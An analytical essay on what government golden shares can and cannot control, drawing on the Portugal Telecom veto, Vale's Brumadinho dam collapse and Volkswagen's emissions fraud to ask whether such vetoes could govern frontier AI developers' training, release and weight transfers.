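# What a veto share can and cannot control inside a company

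## What a veto share is and how it works

A veto share is a share whose holder must consent before the company may do certain things, however small the holder's economic stake. It is usually called a golden share when the holder is a government or a body acting for one. The decisions that need consent, called listed matters, appear in the company's charter, the founding document that sets the rights of each class of share. Governments have mostly used golden shares to keep a say in who owns companies that they once owned or that matter for defence and energy. A current example is the share in U.S. Steel that lets the US government block some plant closures (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*).

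### Who decides what in a company

Three groups share power over a company. Shareholders own it and vote on a few structural matters. Under the *By-Laws* of the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer, for example, the shareholders' meeting elects and removes directors, sets the total pay of directors and executives, and decides on dividends. The board of directors supervises the managers, who run the business from day to day. Their work includes nearly everything an outsider would notice about the company, such as what it builds, whom it hires, and how carefully it tests its products.

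In Delaware, the US state where many large American companies are incorporated, some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, but the board decides long-term strategy and hires and fires executives. Directors must also make good-faith efforts to see that management obeys the law. The board's authority comes from section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which places a corporation's business and affairs under the board's direction, except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The charter exception allows a company to create a veto share.

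### How a single share can carry a veto

A company may divide its shares into classes with different rights, and a class may consist of one share. Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines and nuclear propulsion units for submarines, has a one-share class called the Special Share. The company's *Articles of Association* (2022), the British form of a charter, allow only the British government or someone acting for it to hold this share. The share has a face value of £1, earns no dividend and carries no vote, but its holder may attend and speak at shareholders' meetings.

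The share's power comes from Article 18 of the company's articles. Without the written consent of the holder, the government, the company cannot wind itself up voluntarily, and the board cannot dispose of a material part of the submarine business or of the group as a whole. Shareholders can ordinarily change a company's articles by special resolution, so to stop them removing the veto, any change to Article 18 also needs the government's consent.

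A majority stake gives its owner far more power than a veto share does. Whoever has most of the votes can elect the board and, through it, choose the managers and the strategy, so a majority owner can start things as well as stop them. A board seat gives its holder a place in meetings and access to information, but a single director can be outvoted. Directors also owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, whereas a government holds a golden share to protect an interest of its own and may refuse a deal that every other shareholder wants.

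A contract can grant the same consent rights as a charter, but the legal difference between the two has recently been disputed in Delaware. In 2014, one day before shares of the investment bank Moelis & Company began trading, its founder Ken Moelis signed an agreement that required the board to get his approval for eighteen kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million and adopting the annual budget. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that these approval rights took the board's job away from it and were invalid (Laster, 2024). The court added that Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter, if necessary with "a single golden share".

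Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that judgment in January 2026. It reasoned that terms that would have been lawful in the charter were at most voidable, and that a shareholder who sued nine years after the signing was too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). It did not decide whether the agreement had been lawful. Legislators had meanwhile amended the statute, so a Delaware company may now grant such rights by contract if its charter could contain the same terms (Baker Donelson, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*). In practice, a contract still differs from a charter right because it binds those who signed it and they can agree to end it, whereas a charter right belongs to the share and applies to everyone who later buys into the company.

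A licence comes from outside company law. A public authority grants it under a statute and attaches conditions to an activity, such as running a reactor or distributing gas. The authority can usually inspect the licensee and withdraw the licence, and the conditions apply whoever owns the company.

### Where golden shares came from

*Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), traces golden shares to the privatizations of the 1980s and 1990s, above all in Britain, where Margaret Thatcher's government sold state companies but wanted to keep some control over certain ones. By November 1998 British governments had issued 51 golden shares and still had 20, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. Some were temporary. The one in the carmaker Jaguar protected a 15 per cent cap on any single shareholding and was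 due to lapse at the end of 1990 (Hansard 1986). According to a Treasury minister in Hansard (1996), the terms usually included a 15 per cent limit on any one holder, a bar on changing the clause without the government's consent, and a right for the government to redeem the share at face value. Some shares, mainly in defence, added rules on the nationality of directors, foreign ownership or the disposal of important assets. The minister said that none of them allowed the government to "interfere in the day-to-day conduct of the privatised business". Other European governments copied the device until the European Court of Justice began to strike it down as a restriction on the movement of capital. By ECGI's count, only two arrangements survived the Court's 18 rulings between 2000 and 2013. Britain still has golden shares in several defence companies, and *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel,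 Trump turns to a mechanism* (Hult 2025) notes that it acquired a new one in Royal Mail in 2025.

### What a veto needs in order to work

A written consent right can stop an act only under five conditions. The act must fall under a listed matter. Before the act, the holder must receive notice and enough information to judge it. There must also be a deadline for the answer and a remedy if the company goes ahead anyway. Existing golden shares meet these conditions in quite different ways.

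Much depends on how the drafters worded the list. At Rolls-Royce, a disposal is material only if it reaches 25 per cent of the net asset value or average profits of the submarine business or of the whole group, and transfers between companies inside the group need no consent. To prevent some evasions, the drafters made connected sales count together, and if a sale makes the group lose control of a company in the submarine business, that company counts at its full value. Still, an outsider could probably buy a fifth of the submarine business's assets without needing the government's consent under this clause.

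The veto list at Embraer extends further into operations. Besides a change of control, the Brazilian government can veto changes to military programmes, the training of third parties in technology connected with those programmes, and an end to the supply of spare parts for military aircraft. A golden share can therefore cover more than ownership, provided the activities are specified in advance.

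Notice normally comes from the company itself. Embraer's board first approves the matter, and its chairman then notifies the government-elected director while the company informs the economy ministry. Belgium's government could also learn of decisions at its national pipeline company through representatives on the board. The decree at issue in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) required prior notice of any transfer of the pipelines and let the energy minister appoint two such representatives. They had no vote, but they could ask the minister to annul a board decision that ran against national energy policy. They had four working days to object, and if the company failed to invite them properly, that period began only when they learned of the decision.

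Those two seats also helped the government get information, and the minister could prescribe what a notice had to contain. At Rolls-Royce, the government can have the auditors determine what the assets are worth, which settles whether the 25 per cent test is met. Both arrangements suit things an outside official or accountant can check, such as pipelines and balance sheets. When the judgment depends on technical knowledge that only the company's staff have, a notice in the company's own words is much less useful.

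Deadlines differ mainly in what happens if the government does not reply. The Brazilian government has 30 days to respond, after which Embraer's board may confirm its decision. Under Rolls-Royce's articles, the effect depends on the decision. If the company proposes to change one of the definitions in the articles and the government does not reply within 20 business days, the company may proceed. But selling a material part of the submarine business requires the government's prior written consent, so the sale cannot go ahead without a reply.

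The Belgian minister had 21 days to oppose a transfer of pipelines, and the European Court of Justice upheld the scheme partly because of its strict time limits. On the same day, the Court rejected a French golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because the decree behind it did not indicate in what circumstances the minister would refuse approval. A short deadline protects the company from a slow ministry, but the ministry then needs somebody competent to read the file as soon as it arrives.

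If a company goes ahead without the veto holder's consent, its action may have no legal effect. Changes to the protected parts of Rolls-Royce's articles take effect only with the government's written consent. In Belgium, an application from the government's representatives suspended the board's decision, and the minister then had eight working days to annul it. Private investors, who often hold vetoes of this kind through preferred shares, may negotiate a clause that makes any act without their consent void from the outset. These remedies work only on legal acts. A court can treat a sale as ineffective and return the shares to the seller, but it cannot undo the demolition of a factory or the disclosure of a trade secret to a buyer, so a veto is useful against those acts only if it is exercised beforehand.

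### Stopping an act and ordering one

A veto lets its holder stop an act but not order one. If the British government refuses its consent to a sale, Rolls-Royce keeps the submarine business, but Article 18 does not let the government make the company invest in that business or repair a fault in it.

In its case against Belgium, the European Commission argued that a right of opposition could not guarantee gas supplies, whereas positive measures such as long-term planning or a system of licences could. The European Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning that planning and licences might not allow a rapid reaction in a particular situation, and that precise standards would probably restrict the companies more than a right to oppose specific decisions. It seems possible to accept both arguments, since the Commission was concerned with adequate supply from year to year and the Court with how a government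 could keep control of the pipelines in a crisis.

Careful drafting can bring a veto slightly closer to a power to give orders. Embraer's clause on spare parts lets the holder veto a decision to stop supplying them, so a refusal obliges the company to continue. But the clause only preserves an existing supply. It would be of little help if deliveries became slower and worse without anyone deciding to end them.

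The range of decisions a holder can veto also matters. Laster thought that eighteen vetoes would leave a board like a management team, putting proposals to someone else for approval. A holder who can reject the annual budget can presumably keep rejecting it until it contains what the holder wants. Vetoes can therefore give a holder control, but only if they cover almost everything a board does, and the British government said it had no such aim for its own shares.

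A short list of vetoes works well for keeping things as they are. Some evidence comes from the British electricity industry, where golden shares capped voting power in the twelve regional companies at 15 per cent. Once these shares expired, buyers acquired all but one of the companies within two years, according to a study by the consultancy Oxera, summarised by ECGI. The veto had apparently been holding back many takeovers. ECGI also cites research by Benjamin Werner, who found that governments gave up their golden shares more readily where another institution already protected the same interest. In British water and electricity, that institution was the sector regulator.

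### Training, release, internal deployment and weight transfer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four of their activities matter here.

Training produces a model. Computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data and many kinds of tasks. Developers usually then run further rounds to shape how the model behaves, so training involves a long series of technical choices.

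Release means making a model available outside the company. The developer can offer it as a service, where users send requests to a model that stays on computers the developer controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can switch off a service but cannot recall published weights.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to write software or help with research on the next model. A company can start using a model this way before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and outsiders may not know.

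Weight transfer is any movement of model weights to another person, company, country or data centre, whether by sale, licence, publication, copying or theft. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Because copying leaves the original in place, a developer can lose exclusive control of a model it still has.

Golden shares have mostly applied to discrete, formal decisions, such as a merger or a plant closure, that are visible and can be stopped before they happen. The main alternative is continuous oversight, in which a public authority supervises an activity as it happens and has the right to obtain information, inspect and require corrections. The question is whether a veto over changes of ownership could govern how frontier AI developers train and release their models and transfer the weights, or whether those decisions need continuous oversight.

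## Portugal Telecom, 2010: a veto over the sale of a subsidiary

On 30 June 2010 the Portuguese government used a golden share to stop Portugal Telecom, the country's former telephone monopoly, from selling its stake in the Brazilian mobile operator Vivo. The company's shareholders had just voted for the sale. Four weeks later Portugal Telecom sold the stake to the same buyer at a higher price. A single large sale is among the easiest acts to veto, so the case is a fair test of how much a veto achieves in favourable conditions.

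### The bids and the veto

Portugal Telecom and its Spanish rival Telefónica each owned half of Brasilcel, a Dutch holding company with about 60 per cent of Vivo. Telefónica wanted all of Brasilcel, partly to merge Vivo with its loss-making fixed-line business in Brazil, as Curwen (2011) explains in *An Iberian falling out*. Portugal Telecom had turned down roughly €3 billion for its half in 2007. It had a lot to lose, since Brazil brought in 53 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2010, according to its *First Half 2010 Consolidated report* (2010).

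Telefónica made a new offer of €5.7 billion on 6 May 2010, which it disclosed in a stock-exchange notice, *Significant Event* (2010). Portugal Telecom's board rejected it unanimously. A second bid, of €6.5 billion, was announced on 1 June. The board still thought this was less than Vivo was worth to Telefónica, but it decided to let the shareholders choose, and Portugal Telecom called a meeting for 30 June. The day before the meeting, Telefónica raised its offer to €7.15 billion.

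The government first tried to block the offer with ordinary votes. Curwen reports that the government asked state-owned bank shareholders to vote against it. One state-owned bank, Caixa Geral de Depósitos, held 7.33 per cent of Portugal Telecom. Telefónica reported that only 26.1 per cent of the votes were against the offer and 73.9 per cent were in favour, with 68.7 per cent of the share capital present.

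The government then used its 500 special shares to veto the sale. The company had about a billion ordinary shares, and the state had sold all of its own during the privatization, according to RTTNews' *EU Court Rules Portuguese Government's Golden Share In Portugal Telecom Illegal*. Prime Minister José Sócrates said the government was acting "in the national interest", as Hatton (2010) reported in *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo*. The veto surprised many people because the government had never used the golden share before, according to CIOL's *Portugal blocks Vivo sale, court battle looms*, and Portugal Telecom's chief executive had said it would not do so at this meeting, according to Connectivity Business News.

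Eight days later, on 8 July, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Portugal* (C-171/08) that the golden shares broke EU law. The European Commission had brought the case in 2008, long before the bids. The ruling did not specify what should happen to the veto over Vivo (Connectivity Business News, *ECJ*, 2010). The Portuguese government disagreed with the Court and said it would keep its special rights (MLex, *Portuguese Government*, 2010). Curwen thought enforcing the judgment would probably take another two years.

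Telefónica extended its offer to 16 July. When Portugal Telecom's board asked for more time, until 28 July, Telefónica refused and let the offer lapse. The two companies still reached an agreement on 28 July, at a price of €7.5 billion. The sale closed on 27 September, when Telefónica made its first payment.

### What the veto changed

The final price was €350 million, or about 5 per cent, above the offer the government had blocked. The real gain was smaller because Telefónica paid in instalments. It paid €4.5 billion at closing, €1 billion in December 2010 and €2 billion in October 2011. Under the terms Telefónica disclosed, Portugal Telecom could ask for the last €2 billion three months early if it accepted a price cut of about €25 million, which implies interest of roughly 5 per cent a year. At that rate, the three payments were worth a little under €7.4 billion at closing, perhaps €230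 million, or 3 per cent, more than €7.15 billion paid at once.

Most of the price increase came before the veto. Telefónica had already added €1.45 billion to its May offer to win over a reluctant board and its shareholders.

The veto may have had more effect on what Portugal Telecom did with the money. On the day it agreed to sell Vivo, it announced that it would take a 22.38 per cent economic interest in Oi, another Brazilian telecoms group, for up to €3.7 billion, with seats on the boards of two Oi companies. About half the proceeds would go back into Brazil. Telefónica and Portugal Telecom agreed only to discuss working together on purchasing, roaming and research.

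Why the government gave way is less certain. Curwen doubts that cash alone explains it and suggests that the government may have agreed in advance not to object to the new deal. After the Court's ruling, some analysts had expected the government to seek concessions from Telefónica, according to City A.M.'s *PT's golden shares ruled illegal by EU*. The veto did not keep Vivo, but if the aim was to keep Portugal Telecom in Brazil, it probably helped, because it gave the government something to trade and the company a month to find another investment. Sócrates said after the sale that he had been right to use the golden share, according to Connectivity Business News' *Politicians defend actions in Telefonica v Portugal Telecom circus* (2010).

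### Why the veto worked on the day

Of the five things a working veto needs, the government had plenty of notice and information. The first offer had been public since 10 May, the company called the meeting 26 days ahead, and on 10 June it published a statement about the offer. The government knew the asset, the buyer and the price. It could decide whether Portugal Telecom should keep Vivo without understanding how Vivo ran its network.

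The government had to object before the result of the meeting became final. The chairman of the meeting gave effect to the veto by announcing that the shareholders had rejected the offer. Telefónica called the veto illegal and said that Portugal Telecom's board had taken the same view at the meeting. In its own statement afterwards, the board said only that some legal matters needed clarification and that it would obtain legal opinions, according to City A.M.'s *Portugal vetoes PT Vivo sale*. The directors did not sell in defiance of the veto.

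It is much less clear that the sale was a listed matter. *Gouden overheidsaandeel in Portugal Telecom*, a European Commission notice about its legal action, described the state's special rights, which included vetoes over the election of directors, profit distributions, capital increases, bond issues, changes to the articles, and holdings of more than 10 per cent by competitors. The notice did not mention sales of subsidiaries, but it did not present the list as complete. Telefónica argued that the veto broke both Portuguese and EU law, but the chairman accepted the veto, and the offer lapsed before any court could decide the point. If the list is vaguely worded, a veto holder may be able to block a sale until a challenge is decided, and the buyer's offer may expire before then.

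The government also had an advantage because it was blocking a sale. A sale needs a formal agreement, and the seller keeps the asset until completion, so a refusal leaves nothing to undo. The buyer also has good reason to respect the veto, since few companies would pay €7 billion for shares that a court might later return to the seller. Even after signing in July, the two companies allowed up to 60 days for closing, during which Telefónica expected to get the approval it needed from the Brazilian authority, and nearly all management decisions come with less warning than that.

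The veto protected Portugal Telecom's ownership of its stake but not the income from it. Curwen notes that Telefónica could, as a last resort, have stopped Vivo from paying further dividends, which would have put Portugal Telecom under severe financial pressure because of its debts. The golden share would have been of little use against this, because it applied to Portugal Telecom's decisions and the dividends could have stopped without one.

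### How EU law favours narrow vetoes

The EU's founding treaty prohibits restrictions on the movement of capital between member states and between member states and other countries. A golden share can break this rule even if it treats Portuguese and foreign investors alike. The European Court of Justice's *La detenzione di «golden shares» nella Portugal Telecom da parte dello Stato* (2010), a press notice on the ruling, explains that the state's influence over the company's decisions could discourage investors from other member states. Someone who bought a large stake could not expect a matching share of control. Smaller investors might stay away too, because the share price could fall if the state refused to approve a decision that was good for the company.

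A government can still defend such rights on grounds of public security or another overriding public interest, provided that they go no further than necessary. Portugal argued that it needed the golden shares to keep the telephone network available in a crisis, a war or a terrorist attack, according to a law firm's summary (mmmm.es, *The European Court of Justice Declares That the Portuguese Government's Golden Shares*, 2010). The Court accepted that this could be a matter of public security. But Portugal had not explained why it needed the golden shares for this purpose, and neither the law nor the company's articles specified when the state could use them. The Court held that this left the government too much discretion. The Vivo veto illustrates the problem, since selling a Brazilian mobile operator would not have disrupted telephone service in Portugal.

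In *Commission v Belgium* (C-503/99), the 2002 case about gas pipelines, the European Court of Justice ruled in Belgium's favour. Besides the strict time limits, the Court gave weight to the fact that the state's rights covered only strategic assets and that the companies did not need approval in advance. Instead, the minister had to object in time, and could do so only if a decision threatened the aims of national energy policy. The minister also had to give formal reasons and might have to defend them in court. An investor could therefore predict fairly well what the state might block and on what grounds. However, the Court could judge only the rules themselves, because Belgium had not used its rights when the Commission first complained.

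A government could not justify a golden share just by naming the assets it wanted to protect. The French golden share in Elf-Aquitaine, which the Court rejected, also covered specific assets. It let the state oppose the transfer or pledging of most of the assets of four subsidiaries, according to WilmerHale (2002). The Court accepted France's aim of securing petroleum supplies in a crisis, which was much like Belgium's, according to European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on ‘golden shares’* (2002). The two schemes differed mainly in the limits on how the minister could use the power.

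Portugal lost again later in 2010, over its special rights in the energy company EDP (Gasteen, 2010, *Portugal's golden shares in EDP are unlawful*). Germany had lost a similar case in 2007 over the Volkswagen Act, a law that protected public shareholders' influence at the carmaker. In July 2011, about a year after the government first used its golden share in Portugal Telecom, Portugal abolished its special rights in that company, EDP and the oil company Galp. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the EU, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which were then lending to Portugal, had required this.

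These rulings make it difficult for a European government to hold an open-ended veto over how a company behaves. But the Court did let the Belgian government's representatives challenge management decisions as well as sales, because this power concerned decisions about strategic assets and served a stated energy policy. A right to block any decision that a minister considers unsafe or contrary to the national interest would look much more like the Portuguese and French schemes. To defend it, the government would probably have to specify which decisions it could block and what harm would justify a refusal, answer quickly, and give reasons that a judge could review.

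A government could fairly easily apply such terms to a frontier AI developer's sale or licensing of model weights. The contract would identify what was being transferred and to whom, and the government could have three weeks to object. Training would be much harder to cover, because the government would have to say in advance which of the engineers' many technical choices required notice. A short list could miss the choices that mattered, while covering every choice would mean claiming the kind of broad power that the Court rejected in the Portuguese case.

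## Vale and Volkswagen: state rights that did not reach dangerous conduct

The Portuguese government knew about the sale of Vivo weeks in advance and had a share that could stop it, at least for a month. Two other governments had special rights in companies whose everyday operations did serious harm, and those rights did not prevent it. Brazil held a golden share in the mining company Vale when one of Vale's dams collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The German state of Lower Saxony had a fifth of the votes at Volkswagen and two seats on its supervisory board while the carmaker sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

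### What Brazil can veto at Vale

The Brazilian government kept a golden share when it privatized Vale in 1997. The holding now consists of twelve special shares, which make up R$210.31 of the company's R$77.8 billion capital. Under Article 7 of Vale's *By-Laws*, as amended in April 2026, the government can veto:

- a change of the company's name
- a change in the location of its head office
- a change of its corporate purpose as far as mining is concerned
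- the winding-up of the company
- the sale or closure of any part of its iron ore mines and deposits, or of the railways and ports that serve them
- changes to the rights of any class of share, including the golden share itself

The list does not include dam safety or the choice of managers. The board appoints and removes the chief executive, and the special shares normally carry no vote in the election of directors. The government does choose one member of the Fiscal Council, a separate body that checks the company's accounts.

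Vale must give the government at least 15 days' notice of any shareholders' meeting that will decide one of the listed matters. If the government stays away or abstains, the bylaws treat it as having agreed. At Rolls-Royce, by contrast, the government can block a sale by not responding.

Only the item on mines, railways and ports has much to do with operations, and its purpose is to keep them running. The government could use it to stop Vale from closing a mine, but not to make Vale close a dangerous one.

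### The collapse and the government's response

Dam B1, at Vale's Córrego do Feijão mine in Brumadinho, held back tailings, the wet waste left over from processing ore. It collapsed at 12.28 p.m. on Friday 25 January 2019, when many workers were in the offices or having lunch in the canteen, a few hundred metres below the dam. About 12 million cubic metres of waste buried the offices and canteen in less than a minute, according to the state assembly's inquiry report, *CPI da Barragem de Brumadinho* (Assembleia Legislativa de Minas Gerais, 2019). The collapse killed 131 Vale employees, 119 contractors and 20 other people. The assembly gives a total of 272 because it also counted two unborn children.

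Vice-President Hamilton Mourão was acting president while Jair Bolsonaro recovered from surgery. According to VOA's *Brazil eyes management overhaul for Vale after dam disaster*, he told reporters on 28 January that a government task force was studying whether it could or should change Vale's top management, although he was not sure it could recommend this. He ruled the idea out the next day. On 30 January, the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* reported that the government had concluded "we cannot intervene", in an article reproduced in the Ministério de Minas e Energia's press digest, *Destaques dos Principais Jornais* (2019). Bolsonaro's chief of staff, Onyx Lorenzoni, said that intervention would send the market a bad signal.

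The newspaper explained that the golden share did not cover changes of management, which the board decided. But the government had influence there too, because the state development bank's investment arm was Vale's second-largest shareholder and the pension funds of two state-controlled companies also had representatives on the board. The government could have pressed for new managers through these shareholders but preferred to wait for the investigations, so the limits of the golden share explain only part of its restraint.

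On the same day, Vale announced that it would dismantle its ten remaining dams of the same type as B1 and halt production nearby, which would cut its output by about 10 per cent. Its chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, stressed that ministers had not pressured him. If these stoppages counted as closing part of a mine, the golden share might even have allowed the government to prevent them.

Prosecutors had more effect on the management. On 2 March Vale removed Schvartsman and other senior executives at the request of prosecutors investigating the collapse, according to Teixeira and Samora's *Brazil's Vale removes executives after request by dam burst prosecutors*. In 2020 federal prosecutors asked a court to put an outsider in charge of Vale's safety programme, Claims Journal reported. Under their request, the outsider would identify managers who should be replaced, and Vale would stop paying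 dividends until the outsider confirmed that the company was cooperating. The prosecutors could act without owning shares or relying on a listed matter, but the 2020 measures needed the court's approval.

### The safety certificate

B1 was officially stable. Every six months, the owner of a mining dam and a responsible engineer had to sign a declaration that it was stable and send it to the National Mining Agency. Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, investigated how Vale had obtained the 2018 declarations and set out its conclusions in its *Relatório Final*.

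Much of the case concerned the dam's safety factor, which is the forces holding the dam in place divided by the forces pushing it towards failure. At 1 they are equal, and engineers want a margin above that because their estimates of both are uncertain. The margin matters particularly when a load arrives faster than water can drain out of the waste, because the trapped water then pushes the grains apart. The specialists who gave evidence generally treated 1.3 as the minimum for this condition. Vale's contractor, the Brazilian unit of the German certification company TÜV SÜD, calculated 1.09 for B1.

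In May 2018 Makoto Namba, an engineer at TÜV SÜD, warned a colleague by email that the dam would probably fall short of a safety factor of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not then sign the declaration, and all work at the mine would have to stop at once. Vale was promising improvements, such as lowering the water level inside the dam, but Namba expected these to take at least two or three years to work. The two companies issued a positive declaration anyway. TÜV SÜD justified it with a minimum of 1.05, citing an academic paper that sets no minimum. It did not use this figure for the other Vale dams it was reviewing at the time.

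Vale argued that the Brazilian standard left the minimum to the auditor's judgment. It also pointed out that a negative declaration was only one of 21 items that determined which dams the agency inspected first. The CGU still found the declarations fraudulent, because both companies believed at the time that the dam did not qualify.

Vale also kept an incident from the agency. On 11 June 2018, while workers were installing a drain in the dam, water under pressure fractured the surrounding material and carried waste to the surface. Staff spent the night containing the leak with sandbags. Vale recorded a score of 6 internally but reported a 0 to the agency, which meant that nothing had happened. The evidence suggests that the incident did not weaken the dam. But Vale had asked several outside consultants to examine the incident and gave the agency no chance to do the same.

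The penalties were small for a company of Vale's size. The CGU fined it R$86.3 million (*Nota Técnica 2894/2022*, 2022), or 0.1 per cent of its 2019 revenue after sales taxes. The Superior Court of Justice upheld the fine, Brasil de Fato reported. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian unit was fined R$18,210.51, according to the CGU's *Nota Técnica 2449/2024* (2024). In April 2022, the US securities regulator accused Vale of having manipulated safety audits since 2016 (SEC, 2022). Vale denied this, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). The case ended in March 2023 with a payment of $55.9 million, according to NYU Law.

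It is harder to establish whether honest paperwork would have saved lives, and the CGU left the question open. The mining agency said that with correct information it could have forced Vale to take emergency action, according to International Business Times' *Brazil's Vale Failed To Report Dam Defects That Could Have Avoided Tragedy*. It pointed to two pressure gauges that had reached emergency level on 10 January. But the CGU later concluded that these readings were very probably instrument errors, since some implied that water was floating above the top of the dam. The certificate seems to deserve more weight. If TÜV SÜD had refused to sign it, the mine would have had to stop seven months before the collapse. This would not have made the dam stronger, but presumably fewer people would have been working below it.

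### An agency with 35 inspectors

The mining agency had the legal powers that the golden share lacked, but it had few ways to check what Vale told it. *O Estado de S. Paulo*, in the digest from Ministério de Minas e Energia, reported that the agency had 35 qualified inspectors for 790 tailings dams, and that they also had other work. Under a 2010 law, mining companies inspected their own dams or hired someone to do so. Apart from occasional visits by rota, the agency's staff went to a dam only when they found serious discrepancies in the company's documents. A company that submitted consistent but false documents was therefore less likely to get a visit.

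Federal auditors had already warned about this. In 2015 a dam at Mariana, also in Minas Gerais, collapsed and killed 19 people. It belonged to Samarco, a joint venture between Vale and the mining company BHP. The auditors then examined the agency's predecessor and found that it had inspected only 41 per cent of Brazil's mining dams in four years. In Minas Gerais, inspectors had not visited 67 per cent of the high-risk dams, as IHU (2016) reported. The predecessor had 62 per cent of the staff it needed, according to Brasil de Fato, and *Desastre de Brumadinho*, a briefing by the audit court (TCU), describes how a shrinking budget hampered inspections.

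Brazilian law provided for continuous oversight, but the government had too few people to carry it out. A 2017 law replaced the department with the present agency, which inherited the same staff and premises and took on wider duties, according to IHU (2019). After Brumadinho the government gave the agency more money, and from 2020 to early 2021 its staff carried out 294 inspections at 249 dams. Another 186 dams had yet to be inspected, according to a later report by the Ministério de Minas e Energia.

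### Lower Saxony's rights at Volkswagen

Lower Saxony owns a large part of Volkswagen and holds about 20 per cent of the votes, so it does not have a golden share in the strict sense. When West Germany privatized the company in 1960, it passed the Volkswagen Act to protect the influence of the federal government and of Lower Saxony, where the company has its headquarters.

The Act makes the state's stake more powerful than it would be in another company. German companies normally need three quarters of the capital represented at a shareholders' meeting to change their articles or approve other major resolutions, so a shareholder needs more than 25 per cent to be sure of blocking one. Volkswagen needs more than 80 per cent, so Lower Saxony can block such resolutions with its 20 per cent.

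The state also fills two of the 20 seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives but does not run the company. Employees' representatives hold ten seats. A decision to build or relocate a plant requires a two-thirds majority, so any seven members can block it. The employees' representatives can do this without the state. On other matters, including the choice of executives, they and the state together have a majority of 12 to 8.

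Germany had to repeal parts of the Act, including a cap on each shareholder's votes, after losing its case at the European Court of Justice in 2007. It kept the 80 per cent rule, and Lower Saxony's right to board seats now comes from the company's articles. The weakening of the Act does not explain the emissions fraud, because Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement with the US authorities that its employees had started designing the software in about 2006, before the ruling.

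### How road tests exposed the software

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Volkswagen's engineers could not make a new diesel engine meet the strict US limits within the company's budget and design requirements, so they used software that recognised when a car was being officially tested, from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure. The emissions controls worked properly in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and nobody turns the steering wheel, but the software made them less effective on the road.

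Lower Saxony's members of the supervisory board in 2015 were Stephan Weil, the state's premier, and Olaf Lies, its economy minister. Lies said afterwards that the board had learned of the problem only shortly before the media did, and asked why nobody had told it earlier. The members had a legal right to request reports from the executives. But the engineers had not asked the board to approve the software, and the cars were passing their official tests. Weil or Lies would have had to suspect that the test results were misleading to ask the right question.

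The discovery came from a small study that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned from West Virginia University. The university tested three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road.

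After the researchers published these results in May 2014, California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December it began recalling about 500,000 cars to update their software. When California tested repaired cars in 2015, emissions on the road were still too high. The two regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference, and on 3 September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. Two weeks later the EPA announced the violation, which it said involved about 482,000 cars in the United States, with emissions up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

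Regulators had not noticed the software either, though the first of these cars had gone on sale in the United States several years earlier. They had relied on laboratory tests with a published routine, which the engineers could program the cars to recognise. The US regulators later succeeded because they had road measurements to compare with the laboratory results and Volkswagen needed their approval to sell the next year's cars.

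Lower Saxony was also awkwardly placed to supervise Volkswagen, because it owned part of the company and Volkswagen was one of the state's largest employers. In 2017 Weil confirmed that his office had sent Volkswagen a draft of his October 2015 speech to the state parliament about the scandal. He said this was to check the facts and avoid legal problems. The fraud was already public by then, so this does not suggest that the state had helped to hide it, but a regulator would have had less reason to consult the company about what to say.

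### Gaps in scope and gaps in information

Vale's golden share did not cover dams, safety certificates or managers, so ministers could not have used it to stop work at the mine even if they had known that B1's safety factor was 1.09. They would have needed the mining agency or the state-linked shareholders on the board. At Volkswagen, Lower Saxony and the employees' representatives together had enough votes to replace the executives responsible for the software, but Lower Saxony did not know about it.

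Lawyers can close a gap in scope by adding an item to the list. But to close a gap in information, the holder needs people with access to the company's work and enough technical skill to test what its managers report.

Brazil would also have faced an information problem at Vale, because a government director would have seen the same presentations as the rest of the board. The CGU cites an inquiry commissioned by Vale, which found that information about the dams' true condition did not fully reach the board or the top executives. Staff gave them mostly positive presentations and emphasised that the dams had their certificates.

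Brazil's list of veto rights may simply have been too short. A veto over operating any dam without a valid stability declaration would have made no difference, because B1 had one. A veto over changes of safety auditor might have done more. Before the June 2018 declaration, Vale replaced its auditor, Tractebel, with TÜV SÜD. The CGU treated this as one sign of fraud, although Vale said it had made the change jointly with Tractebel. A request for consent would have alerted the government at a useful moment. But the official who received it would have seen one reputable company replacing another, and would have needed the engineers' calculations to understand why the change mattered.

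A veto over raising the height of a dam looks more promising. B1 was an upstream dam, which is built in stages, with each new section of wall resting on waste the mine has already deposited. This method is cheaper than others, but it makes the dam depend heavily on the strength of the waste. Each stage is a visible construction project, so a government with competent engineers could have refused the later ones. It could not have used a veto to make Vale drain the existing dam, whose drainage problems went back to at least 1995.

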